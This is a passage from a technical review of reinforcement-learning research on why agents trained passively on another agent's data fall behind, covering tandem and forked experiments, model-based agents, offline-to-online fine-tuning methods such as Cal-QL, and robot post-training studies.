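Double DQN builds each target in two steps. One network picks the next action, and a slower-changing copy, $\bar Q$, supplies its value:

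$$r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The researchers could use the active agent's networks for either step, or both, when they computed the passive agent's targets.

| Agent that picks the next action | Agent that supplies its value | Passive agent's highest estimates, compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | About equal |
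| Active | Passive | Too low |
| Active | Active | Not too high |

The passive agent scored substantially below the active one in all four versions, and borrowing targets narrowed the gap only a little. In the last version, the passive agent trained on the same sequence of numerical targets from which the active agent had learned a successful policy, but it still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the tandem effect but does not cause it.

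This result rules out a general inflation of the values as the main cause, but not overestimation of particular actions, because the researchers compared only the highest estimate of each network. Suppose three actions are truly worth 10, 9 and 2, and a passive agent estimates them at 10, 9 and 10.1. Its highest estimate is only 0.1 above the true value of the best action, so the comparison would show almost no overestimation. But the agent would take the worst action, which it overestimates by 8.1, and get 2 instead of 10. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that small overestimates of rarely tried actions can be enough to ruin a policy.

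Another of their controls is consistent with this interpretation. They trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each state, instead of learning only about the action taken. This gave every action a target in the states that the data contain. The gap shrank greatly and closed completely in some games. Where a gap remained, a likely reason is that small differences in behaviour took the passive agent into states that the data did not cover well.

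### Untried actions and the shape of the network

If the passive agent lacks data about actions that the active agent seldom takes, more random actions by the active agent should help it. An active agent that acts at random in 1% of its steps, with four actions available, takes each non-preferred action about once in 400 visits to a state. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the rate of random actions between 0.1% and 10%, and at higher rates the passive agent's score was a larger fraction of the active agent's.

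Randomness in the game itself hardly changed the gap. In one test, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen. This made the outcomes less predictable but gave the passive agent little new information about untried actions.

Giving the passive agent a larger buffer helped somewhat, mostly by delaying the point at which it fell behind. The active agent always trained on the most recent million transitions. Other researchers had trained offline agents successfully on all 200 million transitions of a training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that those agents succeeded where the passive agent fell behind because their dataset was larger.

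The passive agent's score fell when it made two or four updates on the same data for each update of the active agent, so too little training was not the problem. Switching to a better optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

On small control problems such as CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the gap was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. An appendix to the paper reports the opposite for both width and depth, yet describes its results as matching the main text, so one of the two statements must be wrong.

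*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update on 32 transitions changes the top-ranked action in a significant proportion of states. These changes are more common in deeper networks and much less common when the value function is linear. Both agents undergo such changes, but only the active agent tries its new top-ranked actions and finds out whether they are good.

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent use the first few of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. The passive agent did better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final, linear layer. They take this as a sign that over-generalisation causes the passive agent's worse performance, since an agent that trains fewer layers has less freedom to treat different states as alike. The passive agent may instead have benefited indirectly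 from the active agent's self-correction, because the shared layers had been trained on data that changed in response to the active agent's mistakes.

The learning algorithm also matters. The researchers paired an active Double DQN with a passive QR-DQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The passive agent matched the active one in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but it did badly or became unstable in the other two games tested.

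### A frozen agent and the copy that kept training

The "forked" version of the tandem experiment bears most directly on frozen agents. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a single agent normally for part of the 200 rounds and then copied it. They froze the original, which kept playing and producing data, and trained the copy on those data for the remaining rounds. Both had the same parameters when the copy was made, so starting parameters could not explain any later gap between them. The copy's training data came from a good policy, which was also the copy's own policy at the start.

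The copy's score decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. The researchers tried several variations.

- When the copy trained on the original's last buffer of a million transitions, instead of a stream of new ones, the decline was similar but slower. The buffer came from many successive policies, so it probably contained a wider range of actions.
- When the original kept learning for a million steps at a time and then returned to its state at the fork, the copy did better than with a single fixed policy but not clearly better than with the fixed buffer.
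- When the original took more random actions after the fork, the copy kept its score much better. The exploration rate could not have affected the original's learning here, since it had stopped, so this is cleaner evidence for the value of random actions than the earlier comparison of relative scores.

To test whether the upward bias of the maximum in Q-learning was the cause, the researchers trained the copy only to evaluate the original's policy. In one test it used SARSA, which builds its targets from the next action in the data. In another it learned directly from the returns the original went on to collect, without bootstrapping or a maximum.

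The copy learned to predict those returns well, but its score collapsed just as badly. Its estimates were accurate for the actions the original usually took, but wrong, and sometimes too high, for the rest. A network with new random parameters also learned to predict the returns, but it never scored better than random play.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the original always takes action $a$, which is worth 10 and correctly estimated at 10. Action $b$ is worth 3 but is estimated at 8. Each update about other cases also shifts the estimate for $b$ by about 0.02 in a random direction. The data keep correcting the estimate for $a$ back to 10, but no data correct the estimate for $b$. After 10,000 updates, the estimate for $b$ will typically have moved by 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. In about one such state in six, the estimate for $b$ will have risen above 10, and the copy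 will switch to an action worth 3.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, repeated the tandem and forked tests while examining a rival explanation. Earlier work had suggested that offline learners fail because repeated training on the same samples reduces the network's "effective rank", roughly the number of independent features its last hidden layer uses. In a tandem experiment both agents reuse their samples equally often, so reuse alone cannot explain any difference between them. The passive agent still ended with a lower rank and usually a far lower score, but the difference in rank was too small to account for the difference in score.

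In their forked test, they copied the agent after 50 million frames. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed flat while its score collapsed. With the two methods that only evaluate the logged policy, the rank rose and the score still fell, but by less than with Q-learning on most games. Ostrovski and colleagues had described the collapse as equally catastrophic. In both studies, the decline occurred without bootstrapping or a maximum, but the studies differ on how much these add to it.

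In the forked test, the frozen original kept playing the same game with the same policy and did not decline, while the copy that went on learning got worse. The test therefore does not show that freezing damages an agent. When conditions do not change, freezing can protect a good policy from training on data that cannot correct it.

The test provides less evidence about whether a frozen agent's overestimates are harmful in new conditions. The frozen network at the fork probably had many wrong estimates for low-ranked actions, which did no harm while the game stayed the same. Neither study changed the game after the fork, so neither tested what would happen if the agent had to rely on those estimates.

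When developers replace a frozen agent with a new version that starts as a copy of the old one and trains only on the old one's logs, the new version is in the same position as the copy in the forked test. The test's result applies most directly to plain value-based learning without the safeguards that offline methods add. The exploration results suggest that retraining would be safer if the logs included a small share of random actions, although a hospital may not want its robot to take random actions.

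### Agents that learn inside a model of the world

The studies described so far used agents that learn values directly from recorded transitions. Model-based agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and can practise in episodes that the model generates. A world model might seem well suited to learning from another agent's data, because an environment works the same way whoever acts in it.

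Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3, a model-based agent that trains its actor and critic entirely on imagined episodes. The 31 tasks were 18 simulated control and locomotion tasks, eight robot-arm tasks and five simplified Atari games. In each task, an active agent took a million steps. A "tandem" agent then trained on the same batches in the same order, like the passive agent in the Atari study. A third agent, which the researchers call "passive", had the active agent's complete buffer from the start and sampled it at random.

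Both offline agents generally did worse than the active agent. In a maze where the agent has to push a ball from one corner to the opposite one, only the active agent succeeded. The researchers then counted how often each place along each trained agent's path appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent, so the offline agents spent much of their test in places with comparatively little training data.

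In the maze, the offline agents made their first mistakes in familiar areas, where they turned away from the route to the goal even though the world model's predictions were accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training the policy for high reward in imagined episodes, which teaches it to exploit places where the model wrongly predicts reward. An active agent goes to those places and collects real data that corrects the model, while an offline agent keeps training in the uncorrected model.

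Once an offline agent had left the familiar area, the model's predictions became less accurate. The policy then received misleading inputs, and its next actions tended to take the agent into more unfamiliar places. At one point in the maze, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image showing the ball near the goal, although the ball was in an unfamiliar region.

Across the 31 tasks, the world model's prediction error in test episodes was usually much larger for offline agents than for active ones. This error is an imperfect measure of performance. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road between fast cars, one agent performed badly despite a low error, probably because the game sent it back to the familiar starting point after each collision. Randomness in the environment can also raise the error without lowering the agent's score.

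Chen and colleagues measured overestimation in seven tasks by comparing the critic's estimate at the start of each recorded test trajectory with the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. Offline agents consistently gave high values to episodes that turned out badly, and their errors stayed well above those of the active agent throughout training. The size of the error did not always predict the score. In a task where a four-legged robot had to run using camera images, the passive agent overestimated its returns but seemed less affected than in other tasks. In a task where a robot arm had to pick up and move an object, even the active agent's error was larger than the true value.

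To find out whether the model or the policy caused the problem, the researchers gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policy learned passively. The tandem agent improved, but how much depended on the task. It performed only slightly worse than the active agent when a one-legged robot hopped using joint measurements, but still significantly worse when a four-legged robot did the same kind of task. Errors in both the model and the policy therefore contribute to the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that an accurate model gives the tandem agent some of the benefit of the active agent's self-correction, as the borrowed layers may have done in the Atari study.

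Chen and colleagues also gave a passive agent the active agent's final world model and kept that model fixed while the policy trained. This agent did not show the same benefit, even though the model had come from successful online training. They think that a policy that keeps training in a fixed model may learn to exploit the model's remaining errors. As in the forked Atari test, however, the agent was not fully frozen, because part of it, here the policy, was still learning. They suggest a further experiment, not yet run, in which the online feedback stops partway through training.

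They also tested how sensitive the pairs are to their starting parameters by starting tandem agents with mixtures of the active agent's initial parameters and other random ones. Even a slight deviation from the active agent's parameters eventually caused a large difference in score, though they ran each mixture only once. Starting the passive agent, which samples the data in a different order, with the active agent's parameters made no significant difference.

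### Expert data and exploration data

Like the hopping robot, the model-based agents had difficulty learning from expert data. Chen and colleagues split the active agent's buffer in half and treated the later half, collected when the agent was already good at the task, as expert data. Passive agents trained on this half did even worse than those trained on the full buffer, and their world models made larger errors in tests. Mixing early and late data generally helped, except in the maze. The active agent solved the maze early, so the second half of its buffer was mostly repetition, and passive agents trained on the first half eventually did better than those trained on the mixture.

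The researchers then had an active agent collect data by exploring, with an extra reward for reaching places where several versions of its world model disagreed. A separate policy learned the task from the same data. Passive agents trained on these data generally outperformed the active agent, and tandem agents mostly matched it. Broad data could therefore make up for much of the missing interaction with the environment.

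The gain was smaller on hard tasks, because many of the exploratory episodes had nothing to do with the goal. On the four-legged running and pick-and-place tasks, agents trained only on exploration data did much worse than agents trained on task data. Mixing the exploration and task rewards worked better. The best weight for the exploration reward, out of a total of 1, was 0.5 for running and 0.9 for picking and placing, so designers would have to tune it for each task.

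### How much of its own data an agent needs

Passive agents can recover if they get to act a little. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents in a tandem pair act and fill separate buffers, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. The performance gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data in the passive agent's batches was its own, and vanished at 50%.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a somewhat different arrangement. Two agents shared one buffer and trained on the same batches. In each episode, the passive agent had a 10% chance of acting, and the active agent acted otherwise. Over 55 Atari games, the passive agent still scored well below the active one.

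The two results are compatible, since a smaller gap can still be large, but the difference in how the experiments stored data may also matter. A shared buffer of a million transitions contains about 100,000 from an agent that acts 10% of the time. The passive agent in the earlier study had a separate buffer, which could have held a million of its own transitions if it acted as often as its partner. Each batch drew only a few of these, but they would have come from a much more varied sample of its own mistakes.

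Lin and colleagues used their test to explain a problem with ensembles, in which several agents explore and learn from a common buffer. With ten agents, each generates only a tenth of the data and learns passively from the rest. The individual agents did worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data in most Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. A majority vote among the ten often made up for the loss, as one would expect if their mistakes differed. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage in many games comes mainly from voting, although researchers had often credited it to better exploration.

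The comparison also helps separate the effect of coverage from that of interaction. The two agents in a tandem pair have the same data and therefore the same coverage, so the gap between them must come from how far the data are from each agent's own behaviour. An ensemble member's data are probably even less like its own behaviour, because nine other agents produced most of them, but ensemble members still did better than the passive agent in the 10% test. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage of the ensemble's data helped its members, though they did not test this rigorously.

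Larger buffers narrowed the gap for two simulated robots, a walker and a humanoid, but not for a third, and the gap mostly persisted in four Atari games. The researchers had more success by also training each ensemble member to learn the other members' value functions, which appears to give its network better features for learning from their data.

Chen and colleagues measured how much interaction a model-based agent needs. They let passive agents collect 2,000 steps of their own at regular intervals, adding 1%, 10% or 50% to the original buffer. With 10%, the agents matched the active agent's performance and their world models' errors fell. With 1%, training sometimes fluctuated widely, and a few agents did worse than passive agents with no data of their own. The researchers think the score rose after each small addition, then fell as the model overfitted the old data again.

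They then tried collecting data only when an agent needed it. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the world model's error in four test episodes and on the stored data. If the test error was more than 1.35 times the error on the stored data, the agent was probably visiting unfamiliar states, so it collected another 2,000 steps. On average, this added 5.67% to the buffer and performed about as well as adding a fixed 10%. The amount varied from nothing in two tasks to 20% in one where an arm had to reach a small target using camera images.

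The 5.67% does not include the test episodes. A run of a million steps has 200 tests of four episodes each. Episodes in the maze task last 500 steps, so the tests take 400,000 steps, about seven times the data that the method adds to training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on these tests. They suggest running them less often and hope that others will find a way to detect unfamiliar states without acting.

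## Experiments that restore interaction after offline training

A passive agent largely catches up with an active one when a modest share of its training data comes from its own actions. Offline-to-online fine-tuning restores interaction after the agent has finished training on logged data. If acting corrects overestimates, the agent should at first fail in the situations it overvalues and then stop failing there.

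In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) continued training four offline agents through online interaction on a simulated task in which a robot arm must put an object in a bowl. All four began the online phase with about half of the best possible score. Three improved slowly. The fourth used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the value estimates of actions missing from the log. It lost the skill it had learned offline and needed a great deal of practice to return to its starting level before improving further.

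### How far the score falls

Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the fall by comparing the worst online return with $p_0$, the return of the offline policy when it runs unchanged:

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

An agent that starts at a return of 90 and has a worst episode of 18 scores −0.8. The measure is strict because it depends on a single episode. If a frozen policy's returns were normally distributed around 90 with a standard deviation of 5, its worst return in 500 episodes would be about 75. That counts as a 17% fall even though the policy did not change, so only much larger falls are evidence about learning.

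Wang and colleagues gave several methods a near-optimal starting policy, learned from expert data on simulated robots, to test whether they could preserve its performance. Policy Expansion keeps the offline policy fixed, trains a second policy beside it, and chooses between their actions by estimated value. PROTO penalises rapid changes to the policy. The third method trains ten critics cautiously offline, then switches to soft actor-critic without that caution. Each method lost performance in at least one of two environments, and none fully prevented a severe drop.

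To vary the quality of the starting policy, the next experiment trained agents offline on three datasets of different quality in each of three tasks, then continued training them with soft actor-critic. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, performance dropped more for agents with better starting policies. In Hopper and Walker2d, every agent dropped to near-random performance before it recovered. All of them eventually did better than a soft actor-critic agent without offline training.

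Whether the drop in performance is worthwhile depends on the starting policy. Suppose a policy scores 90, falls to 10 when it starts learning, climbs steadily back to 90 over 100 episodes and then settles at 95. During the climb it scores an average of about 40 points per episode below its original level, for a total loss of about 4,000 points. At a gain of 5 points per episode, it needs about 800 more episodes to make up the loss. A policy that started at 30 and followed the same climb would break even after about 50 episodes. Some owners cannot accept even a brief drop. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a hospital's heating and cooling, which must not make patients uncomfortable while it learns to save energy.

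### One exploratory step

Wang and colleagues suspect that overestimates in unseen states cause much of the fall. Cautious offline methods lower the estimates of unlogged actions, but only in states that the log contains. In their example, an agent correctly prefers action $a_0$ in state $s_0$. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$, a state missing from the log. Training never updated the estimate there, which happens to be far too high.

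Suppose $a_0$ gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode, and the agent's estimate for it is already correct. The agent's estimate for $a_1$ is 2 at $s_0$ and 20 at $s_1$, where the action actually gives no reward and ends the episode. With a step size of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploratory choice of $a_1$ in the first episode, learning goes as follows.

| Episode | Action at $s_0$ | Estimate for $a_1$ at $s_0$ afterwards | Estimate for $a_1$ at $s_1$ afterwards | Return |
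|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploring) | $a_1$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | $a_1$ | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | $a_1$ | 7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | $a_0$ | 7 | 2.5 | 8 |

The agent loses 8 in reward on the exploratory step and 16 on the two visits that result from it. During that time, it abandons a good choice that it had valued correctly, because bootstrapping has raised the estimated value of a bad choice above that of the good one. Self-correction then lowers the overestimate.

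A frozen agent with the same estimates would take $a_0$ in every episode and lose nothing, unless something, such as a closed corridor, brought it to $s_1$.

Wang and colleagues also looked for overvalued actions in familiar states. They saved a copy of the critic at the start of fine-tuning, drew 1,000 states from the expert data, and trained soft actor-critic for 10,000 steps, by which point the policy's score had generally fallen. The policy had moved towards actions that the saved critic rated more highly than the offline policy's choices. InAC, the offline method that had produced the starting policy, generally did not move towards such actions when it continued training online.

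The researchers infer that the log did not contain these actions, because InAC had not selected them despite their high estimates. The test does not compare the estimates with true returns. Soft actor-critic always shifts toward actions with high estimates, so the shift alone does not prove that those estimates were wrong, but the simultaneous fall in score makes it likely.

### Critics that are too cautious

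Agents can avoid most of the drop in performance by staying close to the logged actions when they train online. Wang and colleagues continued training with InAC and two other offline methods that do this, and all three largely kept their starting performance. However, the three methods learned slowly, and soft actor-critic overtook them by a wide margin in some environments.

Cautious offline training can also cause performance to fall online, by making value estimates too low. Suppose the offline policy's action is truly worth 10 but the critic estimates its value at 1. If the agent tries another action worth 4 and learns its value, it will switch to that worse action because 4 is more than 1, even though it overestimated neither. Nakamoto and colleagues found signs of this process in CQL. Its value estimates were far below the true returns when online learning began, then jumped, and its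 score recovered during the same period.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), puts a floor under the caution. The critic's average estimate for the learned policy $\pi$ should not be below the true value of a reference policy $\mu$, usually the one that produced the log:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \ge V^{\mu}(s)$$

If the reference policy earns 6 in the example, training stops lowering the good action's estimate at 6. The action worth 4 can then no longer displace the good action, although one worth 7 still could.

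The total loss over $K$ rounds of online learning splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^*(s_0) - \max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\Big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible value and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy in round $k$. The first sum is large when the highest estimate is too low, and the second is large when it is too high. Once the agent in the example has switched, its highest estimate and its policy's value are both 4, while the best possible value is 10. Each round then adds 6 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

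Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 simulated tasks. Regret here is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst possible.

| Method | Average score before | Average score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from logged actions | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL offline, then soft actor-critic | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
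| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Removing all caution at the start of the online phase left the third agent performing worse than it had before online training. Cal-QL's floor on value estimates helped most when the log was narrow. When the log came from a scripted controller that always walked a simulated ant from the same start to the same goal, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With a more varied log, CQL's estimates were already at about the right level, and the two methods performed equally well.

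Excessive caution becomes worse when the agent no longer has the logged data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "unlearning", a drop in performance from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", after which recovery is nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task without the logged data, CQL and implicit Q-learning dropped to almost 0% success and did not recover. Cal-QL also dropped but returned to its starting level.

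The critics' estimates fell at the start of fine-tuning. When the agent reached an unfamiliar state, it computed its targets from estimates that offline training had lowered by design, and bootstrapping carried those low values back to familiar states. The policy lost its skill before the estimates recovered.

Zhou and colleagues prevent most of the damage with a warm-up. The offline policy stays frozen for its first 5,000 steps while it fills the buffer with its own experience, and then ordinary online learning starts. This gives the critic real outcomes from the states the policy visits before the policy begins to change. The warm-up worked better than filling the buffer with the same number of transitions from the log. The agent's performance still dipped at first, but it recovered quickly.

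In these two studies, interaction corrected estimates that were too low, whereas in the example with $s_1$ it corrected one that was too high. Wang and colleagues found evidence that both errors matter by comparing critic ensembles of different sizes. They subtracted the true return of the offline policy from its estimated value. As this difference decreased, fine-tuning improved and then worsened, and it worked best when the estimate was close to the true return.

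### Why the same remedy works in one task and fails in another

Methods that protect the offline policy do well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to what the agent has to lose. Offline training leaves the agent with a policy and a log, and either can be the better guide. They compare the policy's average return with that of the log:

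- When the policy is better, fine-tuning should preserve the policy, for example with a warm-up.
- When the log is better, the agent should keep training on it, for example by filling half of each batch with logged transitions.
- When the two are about equal, it should matter little which one the agent preserves.

The framework also splits the best score an agent reaches into three parts: the better of the two starting levels, the fall below it, and the rise from the lowest point. An agent that starts at 60, falls to 20 and climbs to 90 reaches a best score of 60 − 40 + 70 = 90. This sum is true by arithmetic, so evidence for the framework has to come from its predictions about which methods perform best.

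Li and colleagues tested these predictions in 63 settings, which combined 21 pairs of task and dataset with three ways of pre-training. The predictions were right in 45 settings, and the opposite kind of method won in only 3. Always predicting a win for the methods that preserve the policy would have been right in 27. The predictions held in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better than the log, 19 of the 23 where the log was better, and only 2 of the 8 where the two were about equal, although most of the differences in those 8 were small.

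The critic's behaviour fits this account. In a typical setting with a poor policy and a good log, warming up without the log made the training error on the logged transitions explode, and the value estimates diverged. In a typical setting with the better policy, the error rose about a tenth as much and the estimates did not diverge.

When the logged data had higher average returns than the offline policy, resetting the network to random parameters and retraining it on both logged and new data beat continuing from the offline agent in 13 of 23 settings. In those settings, offline training had apparently made the network harder to train further and taught it little worth keeping. The comparison uses only average returns, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may also matter. It also requires running the offline policy to score it.

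### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Learning from a robot's own trials can take a lot of experience. In an early Google project, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a value network on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts, and the resulting policy picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. That success rate does not separate the effect of the robots' own corrections from the effect of the amount of data.

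Recent robots start from a policy that already works some of the time, so they need far fewer attempts. Zhou and colleagues tested their warm-up on a robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 minutes of warm-up, the arm succeeded in all 20. If the true success rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Another method, which started without a pre-trained policy but kept the same logged data, failed in all 20 trials after 50 minutes of training.

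Most of the newer work uses vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains such a model on its own attempts. The company works in rounds:

1. A fixed version of the model attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
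2. A value network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label on each action that depends on whether the value network rates it as an improvement. In use, the model always receives the "positive" label.

The value network trains on the outcomes of whole attempts, without bootstrapping, so a failure directly lowers the estimated value of every step that led to it.

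In a T-shirt and shorts folding task, the robots collected 300 attempts per round with no human corrections. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items they folded per hour rose 50% over two rounds. Box assembly needed more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections per round. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Physical robots that learn in large batches thus also show the fall and recovery.

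In another test, the researchers targeted a mistake the starting policy often made: folding a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. They always laid the shirt out in a position that tended to cause this. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This comes close to self-correction of a repeated error, but the starting policy had learned the task mainly from demonstrations, so the mistake may have come from poor imitation rather than an overestimated value.

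The robots make several hundred attempts between one version and the next, and people still label the outcomes and reset the scene.

Other groups report the same pattern with much less practice. In *SmoothRL* (2026), a policy's success rate at opening boxes fell from 30% to 20% after 150 episodes, then rose to 40% and reached 90% after 250. On two other tasks, success rose from the frozen starting policy's 39% to 94% for tossing and from 8% to 83% for capping a pen. *FORCE* (2026), which fine-tunes similar models, treats a "cold-start" collapse as typical of the move from offline to online training and adds a warm-up to counter it.

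*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) draws on more than 100 training runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a racing car, all first trained in simulation. It attributes failed fine-tuning to the actor following the critic before the critic has adapted to the new data. Keeping earlier data in the buffer and delaying the actor's updates made the runs reliable.

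Practice does not always help. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) compares two policies for a two-armed robot that packs groceries, each of which learned from 20 of its own successful attempts. The policy with more exploratory earlier training needed 28 attempts to produce those successes, and it then improved from 12 successes in 20 trials to 17. That difference could easily be chance, although the average share of the task completed also rose, from 74.4% to 98.3%. The other policy, which had trained on standard demonstrations, needed 82 attempts, and its success rate stayed at 20%.

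Both robots learned only by imitating their own successful attempts, so their failures did not lower any estimate. The weaker policy seemed to rely on irrelevant features of the scene. For example, it packed a bag of chips when the instruction named another item. Its successful attempts contained no direct evidence against this habit.

Human corrections make other results harder to interpret. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026), robots raised their success rates on four tasks from 5%, 15%, 0% and 10% to 100%, 95%, 70% and 80%, measured over 20 trials each, but they learned partly from operators who intervened during training. The starting policies had seen only 10 demonstrations per task and performed poorly, so these gains are little evidence about whether online training would damage a good policy.

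### Forgetting and other causes of the fall

Self-correction would produce a fall followed by a recovery, but so would other processes. Wang and colleagues group the proposed explanations into three kinds: overestimation, a mismatch between old and new data that distorts bootstrapped targets, and damage to what the network has already learned. The last does not require any wrong value estimate.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) restored interaction in simulation for a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitating an expert and had no critic. The starting policy succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten manipulation tasks. A separate program flagged states in which the robot probably needed help, and an expert demonstrated how to finish the task from there. Adding these demonstrations to the old data raised the success rate to 72.4%. Adding the same number of demonstrations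 of the same tasks, recorded passively from the usual starting positions, raised it only to 60.2%. Data from states the policy itself reached were therefore more useful, even though the robot learned from the expert's actions and not from the results of its own.

Training on the new demonstrations alone reduced success to 28.4%. The best version trained this way succeeded 56.4% of the time on the five tasks that the demonstrations did not cover and 0.4% on the five they did. The version that also kept the old data succeeded 95.6% of the time on the uncovered tasks. The new data were too narrow to preserve the rest of the skill. Smaller updates prevented most of the forgetting, but the robot then learned less from the new demonstrations.

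When Zhou and colleagues continued training without the logged data, their critics' error stayed small on new data but grew on the logged data. A critic can therefore correct its estimates for the situations the agent now encounters while its estimates for earlier situations become less accurate.

Even a learner that does not forget may have to pass through bad policies on the way to a better one. Wang and colleagues mixed the parameters of a near-optimal starting policy with those of the final policy in different proportions. A 70–30 mixture performed at a near-random level, and performance was close to optimal only when the final policy's share exceeded about 80%. Training need not follow the straight line between the two sets of parameters, so the test shows only that policies along that line can be bad.

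Measuring the value estimates could help distinguish these causes. If the cause is overestimation, the estimates should exceed the returns in the states where the agent starts to fail, and should come down as it recovers. If it is excessive caution, the estimates should begin too low and rise, as they did in CQL. If it is forgetting, the agent should lose skills in states it has not visited recently. The robot studies report success rates, which cannot distinguish between these causes.

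These experiments also favour a frozen copy of the starting policy, because the agents mostly practised the same task in the same environment as in offline training. Wang and colleagues define the problem that way, and Nakamoto and colleagues list the single-task restriction as one of their limitations.

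## Tests of frozen policies in unfamiliar situations

In the fine-tuning experiments, agents mostly kept learning in familiar conditions. Other researchers freeze an agent's parameters and then change its situation. Many report the return it then collects, but few also examine its value estimates.

### New levels of a familiar game

Much of this work uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level. Researchers can train an agent on 200 levels of a game, freeze it, and test it on levels with the same rules but new layouts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one of the games, CoinRun, which began as a separate test. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. With enough training levels and time, the algorithms in the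 paper learned a near-optimal policy for all levels, so an agent that fails on new levels has probably trained on too few levels rather than found the game too hard.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used Procgen to compare frozen agents trained in different ways. One learned online with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic method. Six others learned from a million transitions that fully trained PPO agents had produced on the training levels. Three of these six used offline value learning methods, including CQL and implicit Q-learning. One imitated the logged actions, and two used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict actions from a sequence of earlier steps.

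The online agent did better than all six offline methods on new levels. It also did better on the training levels, so its lead on new levels may simply carry over from there, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of past self-correction. The logged data also came from experts, which can make offline learning harder. When the researchers replaced half of it with data from a weaker agent, the offline methods still trailed the online agent, and the performance gap between training and test levels was about the same for each offline method.

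Imitation, which involves no critic, was the best of the six. The transformer agents had no critics either, yet they fell further behind imitation on new levels than on training levels, so the value-learning agents did not necessarily fail because of their critics. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested agents on a single level, the offline methods matched PPO in most games. The value-learning methods seem to have had trouble learning from many levels at once. The researchers measured returns and not value estimates, so the results do not show whether any agent overestimated values.

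More varied data helped every offline method on new levels, while more data of the same kind did not.

### Errors of the policy and errors of the critic

Park and colleagues measured the actor's errors by comparing its actions with an expert's. They examined the critic only indirectly, by separately varying the amount of data used to train the critic and the actor. More data for whichever one limits the agent should raise the score. Across eight environments and 15,488 training runs, the method of deriving the actor from the critic often mattered more than the method of learning the values. The main exception was a maze task with rare rewards, long episodes and poor data, where value learning mattered more.

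In another maze task, more data for the actor raised the score when the designers kept the actor close to the logged actions, while more data for the critic raised it when they constrained the actor only loosely. A critic's errors therefore matter more to a frozen agent when its designers let the actor follow the critic freely.

### Repeating a wrong guess

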